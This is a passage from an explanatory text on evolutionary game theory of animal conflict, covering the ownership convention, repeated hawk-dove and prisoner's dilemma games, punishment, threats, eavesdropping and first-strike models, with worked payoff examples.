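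In the same paper, an example with only Hawks and Doves shows how misleading the names can be. V is again 2 and C is 4. At zero competence, animals that choose Dove act as Hawks more often than animals that choose Hawk do. The whole population ends up choosing Dove at a competence of one sixth and Hawk at two sevenths, but in both cases the animals act as Hawks exactly half the time, as they do in the game without errors.

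## Models in which ownership settles the contest

In the models so far, the two animals in a contest differ only in their strategies. Real opponents usually differ in some way that both can see, such as size, age or which arrived first. In 1976 Maynard Smith and Parker argued that such a difference can settle a contest without a fight, even if it affects neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight. Maynard Smith later compared this to animals tossing a coin to decide the winner.

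Biologists call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. Their usual example is ownership, where the first animal to arrive is the owner and the second is the intruder. The Bourgeois strategy is to play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder.

### The payoffs

Suppose every contest is between an owner and an intruder, and each animal is the owner in half of its contests. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner escalates, the intruder retreats, and neither gets hurt. The owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0, so each animal averages 1. The table adds Bourgeois to the game from the previous section, with V = 2 and C = 4.

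| | against a Hawk | against a Dove | against a Retaliator | against a Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

In a population of Bourgeois, each of the other types earns less than a Bourgeois would in at least one role. A Hawk does well as an owner, but as an intruder it attacks owners that fight back, and averages −1 where a Bourgeois would get 0. A Dove loses out as an owner because it doesn't drive intruders away. It has only an even chance of keeping the resource, so it averages 1 where a Bourgeois would get 2. Either loss lowers the average payoff across the two roles from 1 to 0.5. A Retaliator suffers both losses and averages 0.

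Bourgeois is therefore an ESS without needing the tie-break. A Dove among Bourgeois earns half as much as everyone else, so selection removes it, whereas Doves can drift into a population of Retaliators.

For other values of V and C, a Bourgeois earns V/2 against another Bourgeois, a Dove earns V/4, and a Hawk earns (3V − C)/4. The Hawk earns less than the Bourgeois only if C is greater than V. With V = 2 and C = 1, for example, a Hawk among Bourgeois would earn 1.25, while a Bourgeois would earn 1, so Hawks would spread.

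Besides C being greater than V, the calculation requires that both animals agree on which of them is the owner and that ownership changes hands often enough for every animal to have a turn as owner. Most objections to the model concern one of these conditions.

### Bourgeois and Retaliator

A population made up entirely of Bourgeois or entirely of Retaliators is peaceful, and everyone in it earns 1. When a Bourgeois meets a Retaliator, it escalates if it is the owner, and the Retaliator hits back. Half of the contests between the two types therefore turn into fights, and both types average 0 against each other. If a share b of the population are Bourgeois and the rest are Retaliators, the average payoffs are b for a Bourgeois and 1 − b for a Retaliator, so whichever type starts in the majority takes over. A newcomer of either type earns C/4 less than the residents, whatever the value of V.

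Retaliators lose this protection if Doves replace too many of them. A Bourgeois earns 1.5 against each Dove and 0 against each Retaliator, so it can spread once Retaliators make up less than a third of the population. The threshold is the same as for Hawks because a Bourgeois plays Hawk in half its contests and Dove in the other half, and Doves earn the population average.

Bourgeois can also spread in the stable mixture of half Hawks and half Doves, where a rare Retaliator cannot. A rare Bourgeois earns 0.5 in this mixture, the same as the Hawks and Doves. It still spreads because it earns 1 against its own kind, while Hawks and Doves earn only 0.5 against it. So the mixture is no longer an ESS once animals can see who the owner is. A population that has lost its Retaliators and filled up with Hawks and Doves can become peaceful again if an ownership rule spreads.

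### The fight held in reserve

Intruders retreat because owners would otherwise fight them, so the convention still depends on a threat of injury. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, use "reserve strategy" to mean how an animal behaves if it does fight. They concluded that such a convention is stable only if the reserve strategy does enough damage, and pointed out that animals in such a population normally never use it.

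Owners' willingness to fight may decline if intruders never test it. The table assumes that an intruder stays and displays until the owner attacks, which is why a Dove's unwillingness to fight lowers its payoff. Suppose instead that intruders leave as soon as they see an owner. A Dove that owns a resource then keeps all of it, so Doves earn 1 on average, the same as Bourgeois, and the tie-break does not separate them. Doves can therefore drift in, as they do among Retaliators, and Hawks can invade once Doves exceed a third of the population, half the share needed among Retaliators.

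For selection to maintain the owners' readiness to fight, some intruders must therefore test it.

### The reverse rule

The payoffs do not favour owners over intruders. The opposite strategy, which biologists call anti-Bourgeois, is to give way as owner and escalate as intruder. In a population that follows it, the intruder always takes the resource, nobody fights, and everyone earns 1. A Hawk or a Dove in that population earns 0.5, just as it would among Bourgeois. A Bourgeois earns 0 there because it fights whenever it is the owner.

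Kohli and Haslam modelled Hawks, Doves, Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois over time and found that both ownership rules are stable whenever C > V > 0. In a population made up only of the two, whichever is more common at the start takes over. Any other visible difference between the contestants would settle the contest as well as ownership does. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) gives the example of a rule that whichever animal is facing the sun plays Dove.

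Yet animals almost never follow the reverse rule, so a model that predicts both rules equally is incomplete. Kokko and her colleagues found reports that first arrivals have an advantage in animals from sea urchins to mammals. They knew of only two species in which residents consistently retreat from intruders, the social spider *Oecobius civitas* and captive goldeye fish, and others had questioned the spider example.

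Maynard Smith called his own explanation infinite regress. If owners always gave way, each displaced owner would become an intruder and displace someone else, and the animals would spend their time moving instead of breeding. In *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014) put this argument into a hawk-dove game in which the same two animals meet again with a fixed probability, w. Taking over a resource and giving it up both reduce fitness, so two anti-Bourgeois animals that keep meeting lose fitness every time they swap places.

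If w is high enough compared with those costs, Bourgeois can become the only stable convention. But the reverse rule sometimes survives despite its waste. When fighting did little harm, repeated meetings could even make it stable in conditions where only Hawk had been stable without them. An argument in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen 1987) may explain this. Where territories often change hands, an animal without one may well get one soon, so it has more to lose by risking its life in a fight. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt concluded that infinite regress can help to explain respect for owners but is "no panacea".

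Animals may also be wrong about who the owner is. For example, an owner may leave for a while and come back to find another animal that believes the place was empty. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that such mistakes can make Bourgeois stable under a wider range of conditions. In their game with repeated meetings, mistakes helped Bourgeois evolve where it had previously needed owners to be more likely to win fights. But they did not think mistakes fully explain why the reverse rule is so rare.

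Too much confusion about ownership would destroy the convention. Suppose a share e of intruders mistakenly believe they are owners. Their contests with the real owners become fights, and under the payoffs in the table, Bourgeois animals earn an average of 1 − 2e per contest with each other. A Dove among them earns (1 − e)/2. With mistakes in 10% of contests, Bourgeois still does much better, at 0.8 against 0.45. If e exceeds one third, Doves do better and the population can no longer sustain the convention.

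People also seem to favour possessors. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played a hawk-dove game. Possession led only to Bourgeois coordination, and coordination was highest when the players had earned their possession. But the players were already used to property, so the experiment can't show how the rule first arose.

### Stronger owners and more valuable territories

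Owners might also win because they differ from intruders in ways that matter in a fight. Stronger animals may be more likely to become owners. Holding a territory may also give an advantage, as it does for an animal defending the entrance of a burrow. And a territory may be worth more to an owner that has learned its way around. Many biologists concluded that such differences are enough to explain why owners win, and that convention plays little part.

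Maynard Smith thought his paper with Parker was cited so often partly because field workers wanted to prove it wrong. They had worked hard to show that the resource is worth more to its owner. He replied that this is sometimes true but usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest anyway.

The payoffs support him on whether a difference is needed. Suppose an intruder's fighting ability gives it a chance q of winning an escalated fight against the owner. Challenging then earns it 2q − 4(1 − q), or 6q − 4, while retreating earns 0, so it gains by challenging only if q is above two thirds. Ownership can therefore settle contests even when the intruder is somewhat stronger.

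But by the same calculation, an owner under the reverse rule gains by resisting only if it would win more than two thirds of its fights. If owners won 60% of the time, both rules would still be stable. If owners and intruders were equally strong but owners valued the resource more, owners would gain by resisting only if it was worth more than 4 to them, twice its value to an intruder. A modest advantage for owners may influence which rule a population starts with, but it doesn't make the reverse rule unstable.

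### When territory value follows from behaviour

Grafen questioned a more basic assumption, that V and C stay the same whichever rule the population follows. Where animals respect ownership, the winner of a territory will probably keep it for a long time, so V is high. C also depends on the rule, because it measures how much worse off a loser is than an animal that retreats. If breeding requires a territory and vacant ones are rare, an animal that always retreats will probably never breed, so it has little to lose by fighting. Respect for ownership therefore raises V and lowers C, so C is less likely to exceed V.

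The convention is most likely to hold where possession is brief or the prize is small. Maynard Smith's examples included male lions, which leave a female in heat to the male already with her. Grafen pointed out that access to females matters enormously to a lion over his life, but each of these disputes concerns only one female. Animals that respect age can also avoid fighting, because the young give way to the old but will one day be old themselves. Where the prize is a long-lasting territory, Grafen expected serious fights, which owners win because they are good at fighting. He therefore distinguished respect for ownership, which is a convention, from respect for owners, which depends on their fighting ability.

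Kokko and her colleagues built a model in which these values follow from how the animals behave. Owners breed until they die or lose their territory. Animals without a territory, called floaters, can wait for an owner to die or challenge a living one. An owner's strategy is its probability of defending its territory, and a floater's is its probability of challenging an owner. If both fight, each is equally likely to win, and the loser may die. The number of floaters and the supply of vacant territories depend on how often the animals fight.

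One example from their model shows how large this effect can be. Each floater inspects ten occupied territories in the time it takes an owner to produce one offspring, half of all fights kill the loser, and the death rate from other causes is 0.5 for both owners and floaters. If floaters never challenge, there is one floater per territory, and each finds vacancies at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If every meeting ends in a fight, there is one floater for every eleven territories, and each floater finds vacancies at a rate of 8.

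Floaters do much better by waiting when other floaters are fighting, which limits how aggressive floaters become. Owners have the opposite incentive, because fighting reduces the number of floaters, so a territory faces fewer challenges and is worth more to defend. Owners and floaters begin to behave differently even though neither is stronger.

The reverse rule is still stable in this model whenever full or partial respect for ownership is stable, but populations rarely reach it. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and inspection rates, each starting from a population in which everyone always fought. The population evolved full or partial respect for owners in 592 cases, went on fighting in 398, and evolved the reverse rule in only 10. In those 10 cases, owners' death rate from causes other than fighting was on average 44 times that of floaters.

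The combinations were random numbers, not measurements of animals, so the 592 cases don't imply that about 59% of species should respect ownership. The comparison with the 10 cases is more informative, because it suggests that the reverse rule needs very unusual conditions to evolve from a population of fighters. It is weaker evidence about populations that start with other strategies.

Adding differences in strength made floaters more cautious but did not change the overall pattern. In one example, floaters challenged owners in about 40% of encounters when all animals were equally strong. When half were born strong and the stronger animal always won, floaters challenged in about 23% of encounters. In that case, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of floaters. Partial respect for ownership also avoids the problem of untested threats, because owners still have to fight sometimes.

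Models in which animals can choose whom they meet tend instead towards rules against ownership, according to *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022). *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) explains that individuals in such a network can escape a conflict by changing their connections instead of their strategy. Ownership rarely evolves when the stakes are low, which is when it is a true convention. It usually evolves when they are high, but is then less of a convention. Grafen had also doubted, for different reasons, that a pure convention could settle contests over something very valuable.

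Field observations do not easily settle the disagreement. Grafen noted that a floater looking for a vacant territory or a weak owner will approach many owners and leave again. An observer would record a series of owner victories, even if the floater was preparing to fight the weakest of them. Counting only fights can cause the opposite error. Kokko and her colleagues cite a study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish that left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder retreated without a fight.

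## Models of repeated encounters, punishment and reputation

A bird that catches another eating its food can fight for what is left. Once the food is gone, attacking the thief uses energy and risks injury without recovering the food. If the two birds will never meet again and no others are watching, the victim does better to leave the thief alone. Most of the models so far treat each contest as isolated, and under that assumption selection would work against revenge. Selection can favor revenge only if it changes how the thief, or some other animal, behaves later.

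### Restraint between players that meet again

Game theorists usually study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. For animals, cooperating might mean sharing a find, and defecting might mean taking all of it. The four payoffs have standard letters:

- T (temptation) goes to a player that defects while the other cooperates.
- R (reward) goes to each player when both cooperate.
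- P (punishment) goes to each player when both defect.
- S (the sucker's payoff) goes to a player that cooperates while the other defects.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, R when both cooperate, P when both defect, and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. In a single encounter, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect and get P, although both would have been better off with R.

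Now suppose that after each encounter the same two players meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. One of them follows a rule known as Grim, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then to defect for ever. The other player can cooperate throughout, or it can defect now and keep defecting, since P is better than S once its partner has turned against it. A payoff in the next meeting counts for w times its full value, because the meeting may not happen, a payoff in the one after that for w² times, and so on. The totals are

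- cooperating: R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w)
- defecting: T + wP + w²P + … = T + wP/(1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

A player who defects gains an extra T − R once but loses R − P in every later meeting, and can expect w/(1 − w) later meetings. The condition holds when the expected losses are at least as large as the one-time gain. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, w must be at least one half, which means the players must expect at least one more meeting.

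Because the players meet again with probability w, they never know whether a meeting is their last. If they knew, both would defect in the last meeting. Nothing they did in the second-to-last meeting could then change what happened in the last, so they would defect in that one too, and by the same reasoning in every meeting back to the first.

Grim is also unforgiving, so if one of the players defects by mistake in one meeting out of twenty, cooperation lasts only about twenty meetings. A milder rule, tit for tat, cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for this game's strategies, a format that researchers have since used with language models. Dilão and Graciano proved in *Evaluating deterministic policies in two-player iterated games* that if one player uses tit for tat, both end up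 with the same average payoff per move. A defector gets T only once before its partner starts defecting too, and to restore cooperation, the defector must then take S while the partner gets T.

Tit for tat therefore protects its user from lasting exploitation, but it is a weaker deterrent than Grim. With the payoffs above, a player could defect once, accept one reprisal and return to cooperation, earning 5 + 0 over those two meetings instead of 3 + 3w. Cooperating throughout earns at least as much only if w is at least two thirds.

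### The repeated hawk-dove game

When injury costs less than the resource is worth, the hawk-dove game is itself a prisoner's dilemma, as Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) point out in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*. Playing Dove is cooperating and playing Hawk is defecting, so T is V, R is V/2 and P is (V − C)/2. The condition for restraint becomes

w ≥ V/(V + C).

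The same formula gives the share of Retaliators, r, needed to keep Hawks out of a population of Doves and Retaliators, where an attacker meets resistance from a fraction r of its opponents. With repeated encounters, the attacker meets resistance from the same opponent every time after the first, and those later encounters make up a fraction w of the expected total.

When weapons are dangerous, with V = 2 and C = 4, an animal loses 1 on average by fighting a Hawk and nothing by giving way, so an attacker that meets lasting resistance does best to yield. Suppose two animals share peacefully, each gaining 1 per meeting, until one attacks and takes everything. The table gives the conditions under which the attacker would have done better to hold back.

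| What happens after the attack | Attacker's payoff in later meetings | Restraint pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays Hawk ever after, attacker yields | 0 | w ≥ 1/2 |
| Victim plays Hawk ever after, attacker fights on | −1 | w ≥ 1/3 |
| Victim plays Hawk once, attacker yields, then they share again | 0 once, then 1 | never |
| Victim plays Hawk twice, attacker yields, then they share again | 0 twice, then 1 | w ≥ 0.62 |
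| Victim gives way ever after | 2 | never |

An attacker that yields gains V/2 once and loses V/2 in every later meeting. The condition in the first row therefore doesn't depend on V or C, and w must be at least one half. The victim benefits because it now takes the whole resource each time. A single reprisal is never enough to deter an attack, because the attacker loses only as much as it gained, in a later meeting that may not happen.

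An attacker that fights on does even worse in the second row, which would strengthen deterrence if the victim kept fighting. But the victim also loses 1 per meeting and would do better to give way, which leads to the last row, where the attacker gains at any w. Deterrence then depends on which animal gives up first. With w = 0.9, the attacker gains by starting a fight if the victim will give up after four fights or fewer. Once fighting starts, either animal gains by continuing if the other will give up within ten fights. So an attacker that expected six fights would not start, but one that had misjudged its victim and faced six more would do better to continue than to yield.

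Houston and McNamara (1991), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies in the repeated hawk-dove game*, also studied contests in which Hawk and Dove are the only moves in each round. Hall and colleagues group that model with others in which winners and losers end up with unequal shares. In their own model, the same two animals meet many times, one of them has a fixed chance of winning each fight, and fighting reduces the winner's payoff as well as the loser's. Hall and colleagues simulated each strategy against every other.

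Sharing was stable only when the cost of fighting was low and the two animals were similar in fighting ability. In most other situations the stable outcome was dominance, in which one animal takes the resource and the other submits. The payoffs above suggest why a low cost helps. When C is less than V, a victim that keeps fighting still earns more than one that gives way, so an attacker can't expect to outlast it. When the animals didn't know each other's strength beforehand, those with the most successful strategies fought for a limited time to find out, then settled into a stable relationship without fights.

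Repeated encounters make restraint possible but do not guarantee it. Folk theorems show that when two players are nearly certain to meet again, a very large range of strategies can be in equilibrium, including some that leave one player with almost everything.

The victim must also recognise its attacker when they next meet. If it does so after only half of all attacks, and treats an attacker it fails to recognise as a peaceful stranger, the threshold value of w for an attacker that yields rises from one half to two thirds. If it recognises only one attacker in ten, the threshold rises to 0.91.

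### Punishment as an investment

In 1995 Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoff Parker argued that biologists had studied the exchange of favours closely and largely ignored the exchange of harm. Social animals often retaliate against group members that act against their interests. Clutton-Brock and Parker thought animals do this to establish and keep dominance, to discourage parasites and cheats, to discipline offspring or prospective mates, and to maintain cooperation. In each case, the punisher accepts a short-term loss to benefit from a change in the offender's later behaviour.

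A simple condition, given here only as an illustration, shows what the return depends on. Punishing pays if

cost of punishing < (chance that it works) × (expected later meetings) × (loss avoided per meeting).

Suppose that a thief takes food worth 2 which the victim would otherwise have shared, so the victim loses 1 in each theft. Punishment stops later thefts half the time, and the probability w of another meeting after each encounter is 0.8, which gives an expected 4 later meetings. The expected gain from punishing is then ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, so punishing is worthwhile if the punisher loses less than 2 by doing it. If w is 0.5, the expected number of later meetings is 1, and the limit falls to 0.5.

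A punisher that attacks an equally strong thief has an even chance of an injury with a loss of 4 if the thief fights back. The average loss is then 2, which cancels the benefit of punishing. If the thief fights back half the time and otherwise flees, the average loss falls to 1 and the punisher gains overall. The loss is smaller still if the thief is too weak to do much harm, so punishment should come mostly from the stronger animal. We can look for this pattern in the field records.

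The example assumes that one punishment changes the offender's behaviour permanently. If the effect lasts only two meetings, the return can't exceed ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, however long the two animals keep meeting. The example also assumes that the punisher will be the thief's next victim. If the thief's four later encounters are spread evenly over ten possible victims, the punisher is involved in 0.4 of them on average and gains only 0.2. The other nine also gain 0.2 each without punishing the thief themselves, much as Doves benefit from the Retaliators around them.

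People nevertheless punish in larger groups, and even when they will not meet the offender again. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) call this an evolutionary puzzle, because in earlier models altruistic cooperation between unrelated individuals was stable only in small groups. An investment that returns only 0.2 to the punisher can't explain this behaviour unless the punisher gains in some other way.

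### When a threat is enough

A punisher loses least when it never has to carry out the punishment. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews the conditions under which an unused threat can change behaviour. Cant uses "threat" only for a possible last move, one that ends the interaction or does the other animal lasting harm, such as eviction from the group, departure, or an attack that kills or maims. He suggests that minor aggression may be better seen as part of the bargaining between animals that stay together.

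Suppose two animals gain 10 by living together and must divide it, and the weaker one could get the equivalent of 3 by leaving. If the stronger animal offers 4, the weaker one would lose by leaving, so its option to leave does not affect the division. If the stronger animal offers only 2, the weaker one does better to leave, and the stronger one loses its share of 8 and has only what it can get alone. The stronger animal therefore does best to take 7, so the threat of departure limits its share even though neither animal leaves. Economists call this the outside option principle, under which an alternative matters only if it is better than what an animal gets by staying.

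The threat in this example is credible because the weaker animal would benefit from carrying it out. Cant contrasts it with a kidnapper's threat to kill a hostage. If nobody pays the ransom, killing the hostage gains the kidnapper nothing, so the threat works only if he has committed himself in advance. Thomas Schelling, the Cold War theorist who influenced Price, used the word "warning" for a threat that its maker would want to carry out anyway. Cant expects most animal threats to be warnings, because animals have few ways of binding themselves to a harmful action.

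In the repeated hawk-dove game, a victim following the rule "Hawk ever after" responds to an attack by playing Hawk in every later meeting. If the attacker then yields, the victim earns 2 per meeting instead of the 1 it got by sharing, so the rule is a warning that the victim gains by carrying out. If the attacker fights to the end, the victim loses 1 per meeting, so the rule is closer to a kidnapper's threat, which hurts the one who carries it out. The rule may therefore deter some attackers but fail against more stubborn ones.

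A threat must also be conditional, because an animal has no reason to hold back if it will suffer equally whether or not it offends. Suppose that an offence raises an animal's payoff by 2 and punishment lowers it by 4. If 90% of offenders and 10% of the innocent are punished, offending raises the risk of punishment by 80 percentage points. That lowers the animal's payoff by 3.2 on average, more than the offence gains, so it does better to hold back. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the average loss is only 0.8, and the animal does better to offend even though most offenders are punished. Similarly, in a model that Cant describes, with one dominant and two subordinates, the threat of eviction quickly stops working as the dominant becomes less able to tell which subordinate is at fault.

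Cant argues that a threat also needs impact, which is greatest when the victim can't undo the damage, and perception, because a threat cannot influence an animal that does not know about it. Banded mongooses illustrate two possible weaknesses. Dominant females drive out breeding subordinates but often let them return, and they sometimes drive out females that are not breeding. Subordinates show no sign of holding back from breeding to avoid eviction.

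Threats are hard to communicate because the threatening animal gains by exaggerating. A signal of readiness to attack is therefore believable only if sending it puts the signaller at some disadvantage. The threatened animal may even benefit from not noticing the signal. In *Polistes* wasps, the dominant female rarely leaves the nest, so she may never learn what alternatives her subordinates have, and threats based on those alternatives may have no effect on her.

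An effective threat is hard to observe because it rarely has to be carried out, so a peaceful group may contain a strong threat or none at all. Models of ownership raise the same difficulty when owners' fighting ability is untested. Cant recommends artificially breaking the group's rule to see whether punishment follows, as researchers have done with coral gobies. With cleaner fish, experimenters have instead imposed the penalty themselves and watched whether the fish cheated less. Few such experiments existed when Cant wrote. They often found that threats influenced cooperation, but he considered the evidence for effective hidden threats scarce overall.

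Cant and Young (2013), in *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, explain that complete peace is impossible in the many models that assume each competitor commits to a fixed level of effort and wins a share of the resource equal to its share of the total effort. If neither animal makes any effort, a mutant that makes the slightest effort takes everything. Peace becomes possible if animals can watch each other and threaten to react. It is also possible with fixed efforts if an animal that makes no effort still keeps part of the resource, as when two birds lay in a shared nest and neither can tell whose eggs it would destroy.

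### A reputation for fighting back

A victim may gain by fighting back against an attacker it will never meet again if other animals are watching. With V = 2 and C = 4, a victim that fights a Hawk loses 1 more on average than one that gives way. If a later opponent saw the fight and therefore shares peacefully instead of attacking, the victim earns 1 from that contest instead of 0. One deterred opponent makes up the loss, and a second puts the victim ahead. Bystanders may therefore make a threat to retaliate credible even between strangers who will not meet again.

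McElreath (2003) added reputation to a model of conflict in *Reputation and the evolution of conflict*. *The evolution of punishment through reputation* (2011) applies the idea to punishment. Earlier studies had concluded that punishers usually earn less than some strategies that never punish, so punishment could not have evolved directly to promote cooperation. The 2011 paper suggests that those studies had not sufficiently explored the threat created by a reputation for punishing. Such a reputation could give a punisher the private benefit missing from the example with ten possible victims, because thieves would choose other victims.

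### Bystanders who avoid winners

Bystanders can also reward an animal for starting fights. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) added a third type to the hawk-dove game, the eavesdropper, which knows how its opponent's last contest ended. It plays Dove against winners and Hawk against losers. All the animals are equally strong, and no two meet twice. In the model, eavesdropping made escalated fights more common. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reported that many researchers had expected it to reduce violence by helping animals avoid dangerous opponents.

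*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas for the stable mixture. With V = 2 and C = 4, the formulas produce the following figures.

| | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 50% | 50% |
| Doves | 50% | 10% |
| Eavesdroppers | none | 40% |
| Contests in which both animals escalate | 25% | 44% |
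| Average payoff | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Hawks are as common as before, but eavesdroppers have replaced most of the Doves. Half of all opponents lost their last contest, so eavesdroppers escalate half the time, while the Doves they replaced never did. The average payoff falls by three quarters for everyone, including the eavesdroppers. With C = 10, fights are rarer, but eavesdropping increases their frequency by a larger proportion. Both animals escalate in about 12% of contests with eavesdropping, compared with 4% without it.

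Eavesdroppers avoid some fights. Animals in this population choose Hawk 70% of the time, so if they chose independently of their opponents, both would escalate in 49% of contests. The actual figure is lower because eavesdroppers give way to recent winners, about 69% of which are Hawks. But this reduction is smaller than the increase in fighting caused by the greater reward for winning.

An eavesdropper gives way to a Hawk that won its last contest, so that Hawk gets 2, while a Hawk that lost has to fight and gets −1 on average. The next opponent is an eavesdropper 40% of the time, so winning a contest rather than losing it adds 1.2 to the Hawk's expected payoff in its next contest, on top of the prize. Johnstone wrote that the advantage of a good reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource". In the ordinary hawk-dove game, a more valuable resource also leads to more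 fighting.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, reached the opposite conclusion with different assumptions. In Johnstone's model, chance decides fights, so a past victory is no evidence of an animal's strength. In their model, strength varies, the stronger animal always wins, and fights between well-matched animals reduce fitness more. Each animal knows its own strength but can't see its opponent's, and is willing to fight only if it is strong enough.

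One model divides the population into groups of three. Two animals fight while the third watches, and the third then challenges the loser. An animal that has seen another win learns something about the winner's strength, and weaker animals do better to avoid that winner. This eavesdropping always raises the strength an animal needs for challenging a known winner to be worthwhile, and so reduces fighting. The effect disappears when all the animals are equally strong.

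The models differ in how harmful fights are and who meets whom, among other things, so strength may not fully explain why their results differ. But they suggest that researchers could check how well an animal's past victory predicts its next one. The better the prediction, the more an animal watching fights gains by avoiding the winners, and the fewer fights there should be.

Baker and colleagues extended Johnstone's game to contests between relatives and found that eavesdropping was often most common when opponents were moderately related. When opponents were very close relatives, Doves took over and fighting stopped. In one version of their model, as eavesdroppers became less accurate at identifying winners, the amount of fighting approached its level without eavesdropping.

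Neither model distinguishes animals that start fights from animals that only defend themselves. If bystanders later gave way only to successful defenders, retaliation would become more rewarding but attack would not. But a bystander has no immediate reason to care who started the fight. A successful attacker may be as dangerous to challenge as a successful defender, so giving way to both may be safer.

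Bystanders might instead punish offenders for profit. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*, argue that a community can suppress harmful behaviour by tolerating the exploitation of people with bad reputations. Someone who robs a known offender keeps the proceeds, and so loses much less by punishing than an ordinary punisher would. This works only if the community agrees on who has a bad reputation and the robber doesn't get one too.

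Among people, a reputation for answering every insult may also depend on the presence of aggressive people. *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* describes a computer model in which cultures of honour survive where the authorities are ineffective, even in very harsh environments. In the model, honour cultures and aggressive cultures depend on each other, rather as predators and prey do, and reliable institutions eliminate both.

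## Models of unequal strength, first strikes and short futures

Retaliation protects an animal only if fighting back could harm its attacker. In most of the models so far, the two opponents are equally strong, so an attacker loses half its fights with Retaliators. A much stronger attacker would lose few of them, and one with a fast enough weapon might win before its victim could react.

### How much stronger an attacker must be

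Suppose that an animal can share a resource with a Retaliator, which gives it V/2, or attack and win the fight with probability p. Attacking earns it pV − (1 − p)C on average, which is more than V/2 when

p > (V/2 + C)/(V + C).

This threshold comes from replacing even odds with p in the standard hawk-dove matrix, not from measurements of animals. With V = 2 and C = 4, it is five in six. An attacker that wins three fights out of four still does better to share, because it would earn 0.5 by attacking and 1 by sharing. So retaliation requires only rough parity between the opponents, and very rough parity is enough at these values.

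The threshold rises to about 95% if C is 20 and falls to 60% if C is 0.5. C is the injury the attacker suffers when it loses, so it depends on the victim's weapons. A victim that wins one fight in twenty, but inflicts an injury of 20 when it does, deters an attacker because the attacker would earn only 0.9 by fighting. If the victim wins seven fights in twenty but inflicts an injury of 0.5, the attacker would earn about 1.13 by fighting and is not deterred. Deterrence therefore depends as much on the harm the weaker animal can inflict as on its chance of winning.

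The weaker animal may not need to win fights to deter attacks. In the standard matrix, the winner of a fight is unhurt, but a porcupine can hurt an animal that defeats it. If every fight lowered the winner's payoff by more than V/2, which is 1 here, even an attacker certain to win would do better to share.

All this assumes that the victim fights back, which may not be in its interest. If injury is as harmful to the victim as to its attacker, the victim gains by fighting only when its chance of winning is above two thirds. Against an attacker that wins three fights out of four, it would lose 2.5 on average by fighting and nothing by leaving. Its retaliation would deter the attacker, but the threat to retaliate resembles the kidnapper's threat in the previous section. An inherited rule can commit an animal to fighting back anyway, but each time an attacker ignores the threat, the rule harms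 a weak victim more than it would harm a strong one.

### First strikes

Now suppose that the two animals are equally strong, but an opening attack has a probability q of disabling the victim before it can answer. If the opening attack fails, an even fight follows. The attacker's average payoff is

qV + (1 − q)(V − C)/2,

which is more than V/2 when

q > C/(V + C).

The standard matrix also implies that, with V = 2 and C = 4, an attack is advantageous if it disables the victim more than two thirds of the time. This agrees with the threshold for strength, because an attacker that wins two thirds of its contests outright and half of the rest wins five in six overall.

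A good first strike can also make up for weakness. An animal that would win only a quarter of ordinary fights gains by attacking a stronger one if its opening attack works more than about 78% of the time.

First strikes also make waiting dangerous. Suppose an opening attack works half the time and an animal disabled by it loses 4. Attacking a peaceful Retaliator then earns 0.5, less than the 1 from sharing. But a Retaliator that waits and is attacked first loses 2.5 on average, so it does better to strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above one in seven. Two animals that both prefer to share may therefore fight because neither is sure the other won't attack. Without a first-strike advantage, waiting is better unless an attack is certain.

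Harsher retaliation helps deter a first strike that sometimes fails. If C rises from 4 to 20, the threshold for q rises from 67% to 91%. If the first strike always works, though, the attacker gets V without facing retaliation, so making retaliation harsher has no effect.

Simulated fights between bacteria give a similar result. Many species stab their neighbours with poisoned needles. Some fire at random, while *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* fires back when another cell stabs it. Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, simulated both kinds of cell growing side by side until their food ran out. Retaliators that fired one needle for each hit usually lost to random attackers if the attackers had evolved a suitable firing rate. The retaliators always fired second, and they never fired at unarmed cells, although they still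 spent resources on having the weapon.

In simulations where two hits killed a cell, retaliators that fired back twice for each hit beat random attackers at every firing rate and cell density that Smith and colleagues tried. When a single hit was fatal, the double retaliators lost this robust advantage. The researchers then tested real *P. aeruginosa* against *Vibrio cholerae*, which fires at random, and found that *P. aeruginosa* fires several times for each incoming attack.

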